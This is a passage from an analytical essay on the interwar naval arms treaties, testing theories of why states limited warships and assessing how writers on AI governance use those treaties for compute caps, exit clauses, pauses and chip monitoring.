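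By the mid-1930s many governments believed the opposite. A government that borrows to build a warship pays shipyard and steel workers who would otherwise be unemployed, and they spend their wages at other businesses. On this view, cancelling ships in a slump makes the slump worse. Roosevelt's first warship orders followed this reasoning, and British politicians also came to value shipyards for the jobs they provided. According to Dingman, deficit spending revived growth quickly in Japan and more slowly in Britain and the United States.

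The change was not complete. Hall thinks foreign threats, rather than new economic ideas, overcame the British Treasury's reluctance to spend. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi, had led the recovery through government borrowing but still opposed a larger naval budget in 1935.

The new economic thinking does not explain why Japan left either. Roosevelt seriously considered proposing a further 20 percent cut in fleets before the conference of 1935-36, so the American government had not lost interest in limits. Even in a slump, Britain and America would probably have refused Japan's demand for equal fleets. The lack of fiscal pressure had more effect on how hard they tried to keep Japan in the treaty. Both also had other plans if the talks failed. Britain was relying on Singapore and on separate naval agreements in Europe, and America was already building up its fleet.

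### What four conferences can prove

One case can disprove the claim that a condition guarantees agreement or that agreement requires it. Geneva failed even though there were few parties and ships were visible, so those conditions do not guarantee agreement. Governments agreed on limits at London in 1930 without a new political settlement, so agreement does not require one, although a settlement might help limits last.

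It is much harder to show that a condition caused agreement. Suppose that a condition has no effect and is equally likely to be present or absent at each conference. It would still match all four results by luck one time in 16. With eight such conditions, the probability that at least one would match is

1 − (15/16)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

The exact match between leaders' prestige and agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself. Hindsight may also exaggerate the match, since historians are more likely to notice a president's inattention if his conference failed. And leaders may commit themselves only when they already expect to succeed. MacDonald and Hoover had agreed on the outline of a cruiser deal before the London conference opened. Lloyd George stayed away from the Washington conference because he expected it to fail, though it succeeded without him.

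The argument for leadership rests on decisions that directly affected whether there was a treaty. Coolidge refused to compromise on cruisers at Geneva in 1927, whereas at London in 1930 Hoover overruled his admirals to do so and Hamaguchi accepted terms that his naval staff opposed. But the stock market crash and a change of government in Britain also came between the two conferences, so nobody can say how much a more committed president would have achieved at Geneva.

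Earlier conferences also affected later ones. The delegates at Geneva had reached tentative agreements on destroyers and submarines that the negotiators of 1930 could use, and governments learned from the failure at Geneva to prepare better. The 1930 agreement then made the next conference harder, because the backlash in Tokyo left few Japanese admirals willing to defend another compromise.

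## Theories of why states limited their navies

Political scientists have several theories of why states limit their weapons, and no single one explains the naval treaties. Japan's clash of interests with Britain and America best explains why the treaties ended. The difficulty of hiding battleships best explains why governments limited them but not armies or aircraft. The treaty rules also had some effect of their own, mainly on which ships navies built and when.

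### Treaties as a record of power

Realists think states care mainly about power and security, because no higher authority protects them. On this view, rivals arm because they have something to fight over, and none will accept a limit that would leave it worse off in a war it expects. A treaty is therefore possible only when it fixes a balance that every side already accepts, and it fails once one side wants a different balance.

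Japan's decision in 1921 fits this argument well. Costlow quotes senior naval officials in Tokyo, whom Kato Tomosaburo had asked about accepting less than 70 percent. They replied that they still considered 70 percent "absolutely mandatory," but that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers, so a lower ratio was unavoidable. Japan's departure after the other powers refused it equality also fits.

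The ratio itself fits realist theory less well. Japanese planners in 1941 thought that America could build five or six times as much as Japan, which would have justified a Japanese fleet no more than 20 percent the size of America's. The gap in 1921 was probably also much wider than five to three. Perhaps the ratio reflected the fleet that Congress seemed likely to pay for, but nobody could measure that. If realists can choose whether to measure power by ships, steel or political will, they can make almost any ratio appear to match it.

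### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray took the realist argument further. His study for the U.S. Naval War College, *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (1989), described an "arms control paradox." Gray argued that states that need arms control cannot get it, for the same reasons that they need it. If rivals can agree on serious limits, they are almost certainly no longer in danger of fighting. He noted that countries sliding towards war abandon their legal limits, as they did with the naval treaties in the 1930s. He later made the paradox the centre of a book, *House of Cards* (1992).

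Whether the naval treaties support Gray depends on what states need arms control for. He lists three usual aims: making war less likely, making it less destructive, and reducing the cost of defence in peacetime. His paradox is much weaker for the third aim, because countries that are unlikely to fight can still waste money on ships. Britain and America hardly needed a treaty to avoid war with each other, but they did need one to avoid an expensive race. Britain had already tried restraint without a treaty, and the Americans had gone on building.

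Japan and the United States are a harder case for Gray. Each navy was planning for war with the other, yet their governments agreed to limits in 1922 and 1930. Gray could reply that war was not close in either year. That is true, but the reply works only if he judges the danger from evidence other than the treaties, such as war plans or diplomatic crises. If signing a treaty counts as proof that the danger was low, no case could contradict him.

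Two recent publications repeat the realist case. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, calls it naive to expect arms agreements to ease international tension, and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, criticises the same expectation. The National Institute for Public Policy, which Gray co-founded and where Costlow works, published both, so the four writers are not independent of one another. States have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an article in *War on the Rocks* that looks at a wider range of cases.

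Gray's theory also gives little support to people who blame the treaties for the Pacific war. He thought arms agreements rarely do much for peace and, for the same reason, rarely put a country in serious danger. Costlow argues both that the 1922 treaty merely confirmed decisions governments had already made and that it kept Britain and America from rearming. These claims can both be true only if the treaty changed little when governments signed it and began to hold them back later.

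### Do limits bind democracies harder?

In *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), a book about the United States and the naval treaties, Robert Kaufman argues that limits constrain democracies more than other states. Voters usually want to spend money on other things, and a treaty gives their representatives a respectable reason not to build. A government that can ignore public opinion will build everything the treaty allows. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May cites the book for a related warning about relying on public opinion to restrain the Soviet side.

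The 1937 figures look like strong support, since Japan had filled most of its treaty allowance and the United States had not. The British case also offers some support. According to a study that Costlow quotes, hopes of further reductions made it unwise for the Admiralty to ask for more aircraft carriers, even within the treaty limits.

However, Congress also neglected destroyers and submarines before 1930, when no treaty limited their numbers. Its reluctance to spend therefore explains much of what Kaufman attributes to the limits. Britain, also a democracy, had almost all the heavy cruisers it was allowed. Japan's civilian government accepted the 1930 limits over its naval staff's objections, so Kaufman's contrast fits Japan better after 1931, when the civilians were losing control.

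### Rules, information and regular meetings

Institutionalists accept that states pursue their own interests, but think that even hostile states usually have some interests in common. Agreements help them act on these interests in three ways. A rule makes clear what counts as too much, so a rival can tell an ordinary replacement from a threat. Shared information reduces the fear of surprise. Regular meetings make cheating less attractive, because a government that cheats will have to bargain with the same rivals again.

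The naval treaties set tonnage limits, required governments to announce new ships and fixed dates for further conferences. If institutionalists are right that such rules shape what states do, navies should have done things that the balance of power alone does not explain, and they did. The total tonnage of American carriers and of Japanese heavy cruisers, including ships still being built, exactly matched the limits, and Britain and Japan both waited for the limits to expire before starting their new battleships.

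A realist could answer that each government kept to the limits because it expected the others to respond if it broke them. Many institutionalists would agree, since rules are useful partly because they establish when to respond. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, describes James Morrow's research on violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that treaties helped enemies coordinate their restraint, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. His evidence concerns wartime conduct, which is harder to control than shipbuilding, but it suggests that treaties depend on the threat of a response.

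Regular meetings clearly affected what governments did, but some of the effects made the treaties harder to keep. The conference due in 1935 gave Japanese opponents of the ratio a date to prepare for, and the prospect of new limits gave Congress a reason to put off building ships.

### Joining arms limits to a political settlement

In *Sunken Treaties* (1994), Emily Goldman distinguishes two strategies of arms control. One limits weapons and also tries to settle the quarrel behind them, while the other deals only with the weapons. Goldman thinks theorists who studied only the superpowers and their nuclear weapons took too narrow a view of what arms control can do. In her view, negotiators can use it to change the relationship between rivals as well as to regulate the military balance.

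Goldman and Gray agree that politics matters more than tonnage. In a 1982 essay reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray complained that thinking of an "arms race" as a system in its own right had encouraged Western negotiators to attempt "technical" arms control with little regard to politics. But Gray thought political improvement has to come before serious limits, whereas Goldman thinks governments can negotiate the two together.

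The Washington conference is her strongest example. The powers negotiated over battleships, Pacific bases, the Anglo-Japanese alliance and China together, so they could trade concessions on one for concessions on another. Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States gave up the right to fortify its islands, which negotiators could not have offered if they had discussed only ships. The Geneva conference, which covered only ships, failed.

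The London treaty of 1930 shows that governments could also agree on limits without a new settlement. Goldman's argument may still explain why the limits did not last, since the conferences after 1922 left the dispute over China unresolved. But the 1922 settlement did not prevent the conquest of Manchuria. To survive the 1930s, a joint agreement would have needed a settlement on China that the Japanese army accepted, and perhaps none was possible.

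### Bull's warning about displaced effort

Hedley Bull argued that governments that limit one weapon but remain rivals will put more effort into whatever the treaty leaves out, because they still have a reason to compete and now have money and designers to spare. May writes that Bull used the naval treaties to warn American and Soviet negotiators that limiting only long-range missiles could have the same effect.

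Bull's main example, quoted in Gray's *The Urge to Compete* (1974), is that within two years of the 1922 treaty all the signatories were laying down cruisers of the largest permitted size. Bull wrote that by 1927-29 the cruiser race was causing serious friction between Britain and America. This overstates the American part, since Congress paid for few large cruisers in the mid-1920s. Japan is a better example, because its navy intended its heavy cruisers as "substitutes" for battleships, according to the historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes.

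Bull was right about the direction of the change, but its size also matters. By rough estimates, Britain spent an extra £15 million to £38 million over ten years on ships outside the battleship cap. If it would otherwise have built twelve battleships for £90 million, the extra spending equalled 17 to 42 percent of the saving. If it would have built only four, for £30 million, the extra spending equalled 50 to 127 percent.

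Carriers fit Bull's argument less well than cruisers do. May says Bull gave carriers as an example of the work that the battleship limits stimulated, but the 1922 treaty capped carriers too.

### Coe and Vaynman on inspection

Two rivals that agree not to build can save money without either becoming weaker relative to the other. A common explanation of why they seldom do so is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a government can prove that it is complying by letting its rival look. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why governments so often refuse, and answer that inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war. Their argument has five steps:

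1. A government will cheat if the likely gain is greater than the likely punishment, so its rival needs a good enough chance of catching it. They call this the transparency requirement.
2. If spies and newspapers already provide that chance, a treaty needs no inspectors.
3. If they do not, the government must let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors may discover weaknesses as well as weapons. If they learn too much, the rival will gain more by attacking or outbuilding the inspected country than by keeping the treaty. Avoiding this is the security requirement.
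5. A treaty is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to meet the transparency requirement without breaking the security requirement.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Country A is watching country B, and each gets 10 points from keeping a treaty on aircraft. If B secretly builds aircraft and gets away with it, it gets 30 points, and if A catches it in time, it gets nothing. When the chance of being caught is *p*, B will keep the treaty if

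30 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 10, which means that *p* must be at least 67 percent.

Suppose that A's spies have only a 20 percent chance of catching B cheating, so inspectors must add another 47 percentage points to deter B. A could also break the treaty and use what the inspectors learned. Suppose that breaking the treaty would be worth 4 points to A without inspections, and 2 more for every 10 percentage points that inspectors add. A will keep the treaty only while breaking it is worth no more than 10 points, so inspectors can safely add at most 30 percentage points. That brings the chance of catching B to 50 percent, below the 67 percent needed to stop B from cheating.

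If the inspectors' discoveries were worth half as much to A, inspectors could safely add 60 percentage points to the chance of catching B, and any chance between 67 and 80 percent would work. But a battleship takes years to build, which gives A time to respond, so B might gain only 15 points from cheating. A 33 percent chance of being caught would then be enough, and spies might provide a 90 percent chance.

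| Example | Chance of detection without inspectors | Chance needed to deter cheating | Highest chance that is safe for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 90% | 33% | No inspectors needed | Treaty without inspectors |
| Aircraft, inspectors learn little else | 20% | 67% | 80% | Treaty with inspectors |
| Aircraft, inspectors learn a lot else | 20% | 67% | 50% | No treaty |

Coe and Vaynman's full model covers many periods. Without inspectors, B can be trusted to comply if

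δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects the work if it doesn't produce the weapon. S is the total value the treaty saves, G is what B gains from having the weapon compared with being punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. A weapon that takes a long time to develop has a low λ, which makes cheating less tempting. Only B can arm in the model, but the main results still hold in an online appendix where both sides can, as they could with navies.

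### Battleships, armies and aircraft

British records support Coe and Vaynman on ships. An official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear "from one source or another" if a country started a battleship or submarine. In 1932 the Admiralty thought inspection was clearly unnecessary for counting ships or checking their gun sizes. It admitted that spies could miss a small excess in a ship's weight, but not a large one. Japan's overweight cruisers were small violations of this kind, and the treaties survived them.

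Armies and aircraft were harder to monitor than navies. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers. The Allies had shown that inspection was possible when they supervised German disarmament after the First World War. Both the British and the French thought this had worked, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse inspection.

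When governments discussed general inspection in the early 1930s, Britain objected because it wanted to hide its shortages. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. The navy minister called the shortages the "bareness of the cupboard." American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

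The American worry matches the theory closely. British ministers worried partly that France, their ally, would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. The model has only two rivals, so it leaves this out.

Civilian uses also make a technology harder to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that governments could in principle have banned all mechanised vehicles, and spies could have checked compliance, but the ban might have cost the civilian economy too much. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) treat this as a general problem in *Dual Use Deception*, because states want to limit military competition without giving up useful civilian technology.

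Coe and Vaynman also understate how much the naval powers relied on cooperation. They count voluntary reports as a form of cooperative monitoring, and the 1922 treaty required notices of new capital ships, yet they write that the treaties had no provision for such monitoring. These notices revealed few secrets, so they do not damage the main argument, but they support the institutionalists' point about information.

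The theory explains which weapons governments limited better than it explains when they limited them. Warships were about as easy to see in 1927, when the Geneva conference failed, as in 1930, when the London conference produced a treaty. Coe and Vaynman claim that with good enough monitoring, it does not matter whether one side wants to overturn the existing balance. It mattered a great deal in 1934, because Japan openly asked for a larger share and gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. They mention this only in a footnote, where they attribute it to political change.

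### Which evidence favours which theory

The table below sets the main observations against the theories. The last column gives other explanations that would also fit.

| Observation | Theory it favours most | What else would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Governments limited warships but not armies or aircraft | Coe and Vaynman | Fewer countries had large navies |
| Navies built ships to the exact limits and waited for expiry dates | Institutionalists | Fear of how rivals would respond |
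| Navies built more large cruisers after 1922 | Bull | Old cruisers needed replacing |
| America stayed below its limits while Japan nearly filled its own | Kaufman | Congress did not want to spend |
| Washington produced a wider bargain than Geneva attempted | Goldman | Leaders tried harder at Washington |
| Japan left when the others refused equality | Realists | Resentment of Japan's lower rank |

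Some important events, such as the signing of the 1922 treaty, fit almost all of the theories and so give little help in choosing between them. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by John D. Maurer (2018; not the naval historian John H. Maurer), suggests a reason. It argues that people want arms control for three purposes: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Successful agreements have usually served more than one. In 1922 peace groups got fewer battleships, Hughes got an end to the battleship race, and Kato Tomosaburo got a limit on a fleet that Japan could not match.

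The survival of the limits after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 also fits more than one theory. An institutionalist can say that the rules outlasted the good relations that had produced them. A realist can say that Japan stayed because the treaties still held back a richer rival that had not begun to build seriously. Geneva is hard for all of these theories to explain, because the United States and Britain were very unlikely to fight and could easily count each other's ships, yet failed to agree on limits. The choices of Coolidge and the British Cabinet explain that failure better than any of the theories do.

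## How writers on AI use the naval treaties

Writers on AI cite the naval treaties both for and against limiting AI. The historical record supports some of their narrower claims, such as the claim that rivals can agree on exact limits and list what each must give up. It gives little support to the claims that Japan gained by leaving the treaties or that a ten-year pause in building caused the huge American fleet of the Second World War.

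### Did Japan gain by leaving?

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, urges the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Written shortly before a 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, it gives two historical warnings. One is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly broke on a huge scale. The other is the Washington treaty, which the paper says favoured the country willing to leave it, because Japan withdrew in 1934 and "began unrestricted construction" when the other countries had planned their navies around the treaty's limits.

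The dates do not fit this account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice |
| 31 December 1936 | The limits on fleet size lapse for every country |
| 1 January 1937 | Britain begins two new battleships |
| 27 October 1937 | The United States begins the battleship *North Carolina* |
| 4 November 1937 | Japan begins the giant battleship *Yamato* |
| December 1941 | The *Yamato* enters service, a week after Pearl Harbor |

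After Japan gave notice, the limits still applied to it for two more years and then ended for everyone at once. Both of Japan's rivals started new battleships before it did. WW2DB's *4 Nov 1937* gives the date Japan started the *Yamato*, and Passengers in History's *Yamato IJNS* gives the date it entered service. In 1936, after Britain used a clause of the 1930 treaty to keep five old cruisers, Saito formally told the Americans that Japan would keep one, of 3,120 tons, which suggests that Japan was still observing the limits.

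Japan used the notice period to prepare. In 1928-29 its designers still kept their battleship sketches within the 35,000-ton limit, according to Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018). In 1934 and 1935 they considered 24 designs of 49,000 to 68,000 tons, according to Navypedia, an online reference on warships. The treaty did not forbid drawings, but these are hard to reconcile with Saito's assurance, given with the notice, that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement." Few people believed that assurance. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called the Japanese declaration hypocritical and said Japan's exit had been predicted for so long that it changed little.

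The institute could make a better argument from the weaker treaty of 1936, which ran to the end of 1942, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Under that treaty, the United States, Britain and France still limited the size of each ship and told one another what they were building. Japan did neither. The three countries kept to 35,000 tons for a battleship until 1938, when they raised the limit to 45,000. Japan's *Yamato* weighed 72,800 metric tons fully loaded. Japan also hid the size of the ship's 18.1-inch guns by calling them a "special type" of 16-inch gun, and NavWeaps reports that an intercepted message of October 1943 helped mislead American intelligence about them. Japan's exit therefore deprived the other powers of information as well as a limit.

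Even so, leaving the treaties was a bad decision for Japan. By 1941 its own planners expected its navy to fall far behind that of the United States. Whether a country gains by leaving a treaty depends largely on who can build faster afterwards, and Japan's exit freed a much richer rival to build.

The R Street Institute also argues that both treaties failed because cheating was easy and hard to detect. This fairly describes the Soviet case, but Japan gave two years' written notice that it was leaving, so better inspection would not have kept it in the treaty. The institute separately claims that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which this history neither supports nor refutes.

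### Scrapping ships by name

Supporters of limits use the 1922 treaty more modestly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty, with notes on the precedents for each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would cap the computing power used to train AI and monitor nearly all AI chips.

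Writers on AI cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, since it made navies scrap dozens of capital ships, which it listed by name. They also cite its inventories of ships and its rule that governments announce replacements. They argue that exact figures prevent the disputes over meaning that vaguer wording allows.

The tables in the official British text, FCDO (1924), name 64 ships for immediate disposal: 28 American, 20 British and 16 Japanese. They also list 12 ships by number alone, because Britain had only ordered four of them and Japan had not started the other eight. Naming ships left little room for argument, since anyone could find out whether a named battleship still existed. Weight limits worked less well because a ship's weight is much harder to check than its existence, as Japan's overweight cruisers showed.

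The nearest equivalent in the MIRI draft is a register of large groups of AI chips, which governments would update every 90 days with the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Inspectors can count chips and match them to a list, as they could with ships. But a country could carry out a forbidden training run on chips it lawfully owns, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors and monitoring equipment inside data centres. The naval treaties had no inspectors, so the draft relies on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements for this part.

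### The exit clause

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how an agreement to limit the most capable AI models should end, and compares the exit terms of eight earlier agreements. One is the Washington treaty. Under Article XXIII, it would run until at least the end of 1936 and would end only after a country had given two years' notice. Notice given by the end of 1934 would end the treaty at the end of 1936, while notice given in June 1938, for example, would end it in June 1940. Any of the five countries could give notice without a reason, and doing so ended the treaty for all of them. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, accepted in December 1934 that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

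Finke is right that the treaty required two years' notice but wrong about when a country could give it. Finke writes that a country could give notice only after about 14 years, which would have made the limits last at least 16 years, and that Japan did so at the end of a "24-year period." The treaty had no such period. According to Foreign Relations of the United States, it took effect on 17 August 1923, so its minimum term was a little over 13 years, or nearly 15 from the signing. Japan gave notice two years before that term ended, when the treaty had been in force for about 11 years.

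The error matters less than the conclusion Finke draws. Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. But if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. That is a strange lesson to take from a treaty that any signatory could end without explanation. Perhaps Finke means that no country could leave while the others stayed bound. That is true, but a country that can end the limits for everyone has more power than one that can only leave alone.

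The naval case is more useful for judging how long the notice period should be. The naval period of two years was twice the longest in the other seven agreements, and rivals had further time to respond while ships were being built. Seven years passed between Japan's notice and the completion of the *Yamato*. Finke bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started building one. But a member that left would probably have data centres already, and could start a forbidden training run as soon as the notice expired. A short notice period therefore helps protect members against outsiders but leaves them less protected against one another.

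The MIRI draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Japan faced no such condition in 1934 and left with its fleet and shipyards intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding little precedent for this demand.

### Does a pause store up a surge?

In online debates, some opponents of an AI pause argue that it would only delay progress and then release it all at once. They say developers would stop large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, so the first models after the pause would be a sudden jump in capability. They cite the American navy, which built few large ships between the wars while aircraft kept improving. Then, between 1941 and 1945, American yards built about 140 aircraft carriers, most of them small.

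The treaties did postpone some building. The 1922 treaty's schedule allowed the United States and Britain to begin ten battleships each between 1931 and 1936, but the 1930 treaty extended the building holiday. Each country therefore postponed up to 350,000 tons, at 35,000 tons a ship.

However, most of the wartime surge was in carriers, destroyers and other types that the United States could have built in larger numbers under the treaties if Congress had paid for them. The country completed ten new battleships during the war, and the 1922 schedule would have let it begin at least that many by 1936.

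The timing also suggests that the war caused the surge. If the end of the limits had caused it, it should have started in 1937, but Congress approved the largest increase in 1940, after Germany conquered France. A war with Japan would have made the United States build a huge fleet whether or not it had signed a treaty in 1922.

One participant in these debates looked for the same pattern in other navies and found it only in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones. But those figures mixed warships with support vessels and contained large errors, so they are weak evidence either way.

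The treaty's effect on the kind of ships America built is harder to judge. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a presentation for wargamers, suggests that without the treaty the navy would have finished its battleships by about 1926 and developed carriers quite differently, perhaps as hybrids with heavy guns. This is informed guesswork, but it illustrates how a pause can redirect effort as well as delay it.

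The surge argument could still be right about AI, because a pause in training might leave more capacity behind than the naval holiday did. Britain's armour mills shrank for lack of orders, but chip factories would probably keep growing during a pause because people would still need chips to run existing models. This is a serious problem for an agreement that limits only training compute, the kind Finke assumes. Finke also warns that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing, much as Japan's designers did in 1934 and 1935. To prevent this, the MIRI draft restricts research into better training methods and allows a cap on yearly chip production.

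### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI treaties altogether, citing precedents other than the naval treaties. They wrote for the National Institute for Public Policy, where Colin Gray's view of arms control remains influential. They argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while China's government would let its own companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in AI, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They think inspectors could not help much, because the same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email or a protein design without any visible change. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and skilled workers.

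Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases are Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, Soviet violations of nuclear agreements, and Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes helped countries build weapons. The Versailles case fits their argument poorly. The victors imposed that treaty on Germany, and the problem was enforcement rather than detection, since they themselves say that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to act. Atoms for Peace spread a technology, so it is a poor guide to agreements that restrict one. It does suggest a risk in the MIRI draft, though, which offers countries access to chips as a reason to join.

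The naval treaties would have complicated their case. Japan, the weaker power, kept roughly to the limits for 14 years because they held back a richer rival. A country that is behind may have good reason to comply as long as a treaty slows the leader. But Japan left once its leaders wanted a different balance, as Gray would have predicted.

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence also counts against export controls, the policy they prefer. To show how hard a treaty would be to enforce, they describe smuggled Nvidia chips and Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. These are failures of export controls. They reply that governments could enforce the controls more strictly, but supporters of a treaty could also argue for stricter enforcement.

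### What makes a comparison sound

A historical comparison is useful only if whatever produced the result in the old case is also present in the new one. That ships are made of steel and AI models of numbers does not matter in itself. It matters if it changes how quickly a country can build, or how easily others can see what it is doing. The features that have to match depend on the claim:

| Claim about an AI treaty | What has to match |
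|---|---|
| A country would gain by leaving | How fast it and its rivals could build afterwards, and how much warning they would have |
| Exact lists would prevent disputes | Whether others could identify each item and tell that it was gone |
| A pause would store up a surge | Whether the capacity to build would grow during the pause, and whether a war or similar emergency would follow |
| A rival would cheat | Whether it signed willingly, and whether others would respond |

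Writers also need to say what they count as success, and over what period. Finke calls the Washington treaty a relative success and the R Street Institute calls it a failure, largely because Finke is considering the years when the limits held and the institute is considering the years after Japan gave notice. Even a clear success is limited evidence because, as Scher and colleagues write, precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective."

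Picking one or two cases is misleading because almost any conclusion has a treaty to support it. Suppose that a writer can choose among eight treaties, each as likely to have failed as to have succeeded. The chance that at least two of them failed is

1 − (1 + 8)/2<sup>8</sup> = 247/256, or about 96 percent.

The chance of finding at least two successes is the same. Two well-chosen examples are therefore almost no evidence of how often treaties work, and a survey like Finke's is a better starting point. But a survey of signed treaties leaves out rivals who tried to agree and failed, such as Britain and America at Geneva in 1927. Any estimate of whether the United States and China could agree to limit AI needs to include those failures too.

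## The conditions for agreement in AI development in 2026

Few of the conditions that helped the naval powers agree in 1922 and 1930 fully hold for AI at the end of 2026. It helps that the United States and China lead the field, that large data centres are hard to hide, and that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But limits on AI would save governments little money, President Donald Trump is reluctant to slow American companies, and China is unlikely to sign a deal that keeps it in second place. The table below applies the eight conditions from the naval conferences to a possible US-Chinese agreement to slow the most capable AI.

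| Condition | Does it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Partly | Two countries lead, but private companies build the models and some publish them |
| Slow, visible weapons | Partly | Others can see large data centres but not what the chips inside are computing |
| Fiscal pressure | No | Private investors pay for most AI and hope to profit |
| Public demand | Partly | It is strong in the United States, but Chinese leaders do not face voters |
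| Leaders' prestige | No | Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to talk, not to limit anything |
| Civilian control | Partly | Governments could overrule developers, but some developers want limits more than Trump does |
| Political settlement | No | The disputes over trade and chip exports are still open |
| No revisionist power | Doubtful | China wants to lead in technology, and the United States wants to stay ahead |

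### Two governments and many developers

An agreement on AI could begin with two governments, whereas three settled the main naval terms. *America First*, an online essay, calls China the only country besides the United States with a serious AI industry. It also claims that only the United States can build a frontier model, one of the most capable models, and raises the question of whether the country could therefore slow down alone. Doing so would require no treaty, but it would give China a chance to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with far less computing power than American researchers have. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too.

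The naval powers owned their fleets, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models. A government that signed an agreement would have to make its companies follow it. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what this would take in the United States. Developers would first have to agree on what counts as a slower pace, and then on who would check that they kept to it. The government would have to write these terms into law so that no company could back out. Leicht warns that if even one major developer refused, the risk would fall very little. China may have an easier start, because over the past four years its regulators have built a compulsory system for registering and testing AI models.

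Some developers, including leading Chinese ones, also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that make up a model. Anyone with suitable computers can then copy, run and modify the model. The Washington treaty required countries to scrap battleships, but no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agreement could still slow the arrival of new models.

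Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that a working agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from the other states that host chips and cloud-computing services. Without that help, a developer could rent computing power in a country outside the agreement.

### Visible data centres and hidden computing

Battleships took about three years to build, and foreign governments usually heard about them. AI data centres are quicker to build but also hard to hide if they are large. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size a data centre becomes too small to find. They divide the work of checking an agreement into three tasks:

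1. Make sure that monitored chips do not break the rules.
2. Track new chips from the factory to a monitored site.
3. Find existing chips that someone has hidden.

They think governments could manage the first two. If monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to a whole site. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

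Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as the site gets smaller. The table below uses the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as the unit. The last column is a calculation for the 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP example model, again assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| Size of site, in H100s | Power | What a satellite could look for | Time to train the example model |
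|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 17 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | 6 months |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 5 years |

A 1-megawatt data centre, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find, could still train a fairly large model in half a year. Electricity records would not help much to find it, because many thousands of data centres are of similar size or larger.

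The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites. But the figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

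Sales records help limit how much a country could hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That gap is very large compared with the naval case, where no government could have lost track of a battleship.

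Observers could easily tell a battleship under construction from a merchant ship, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To tell which it is doing, inspectors need access to the chips. They could, for example, use cameras, measure power and network traffic, or repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match.

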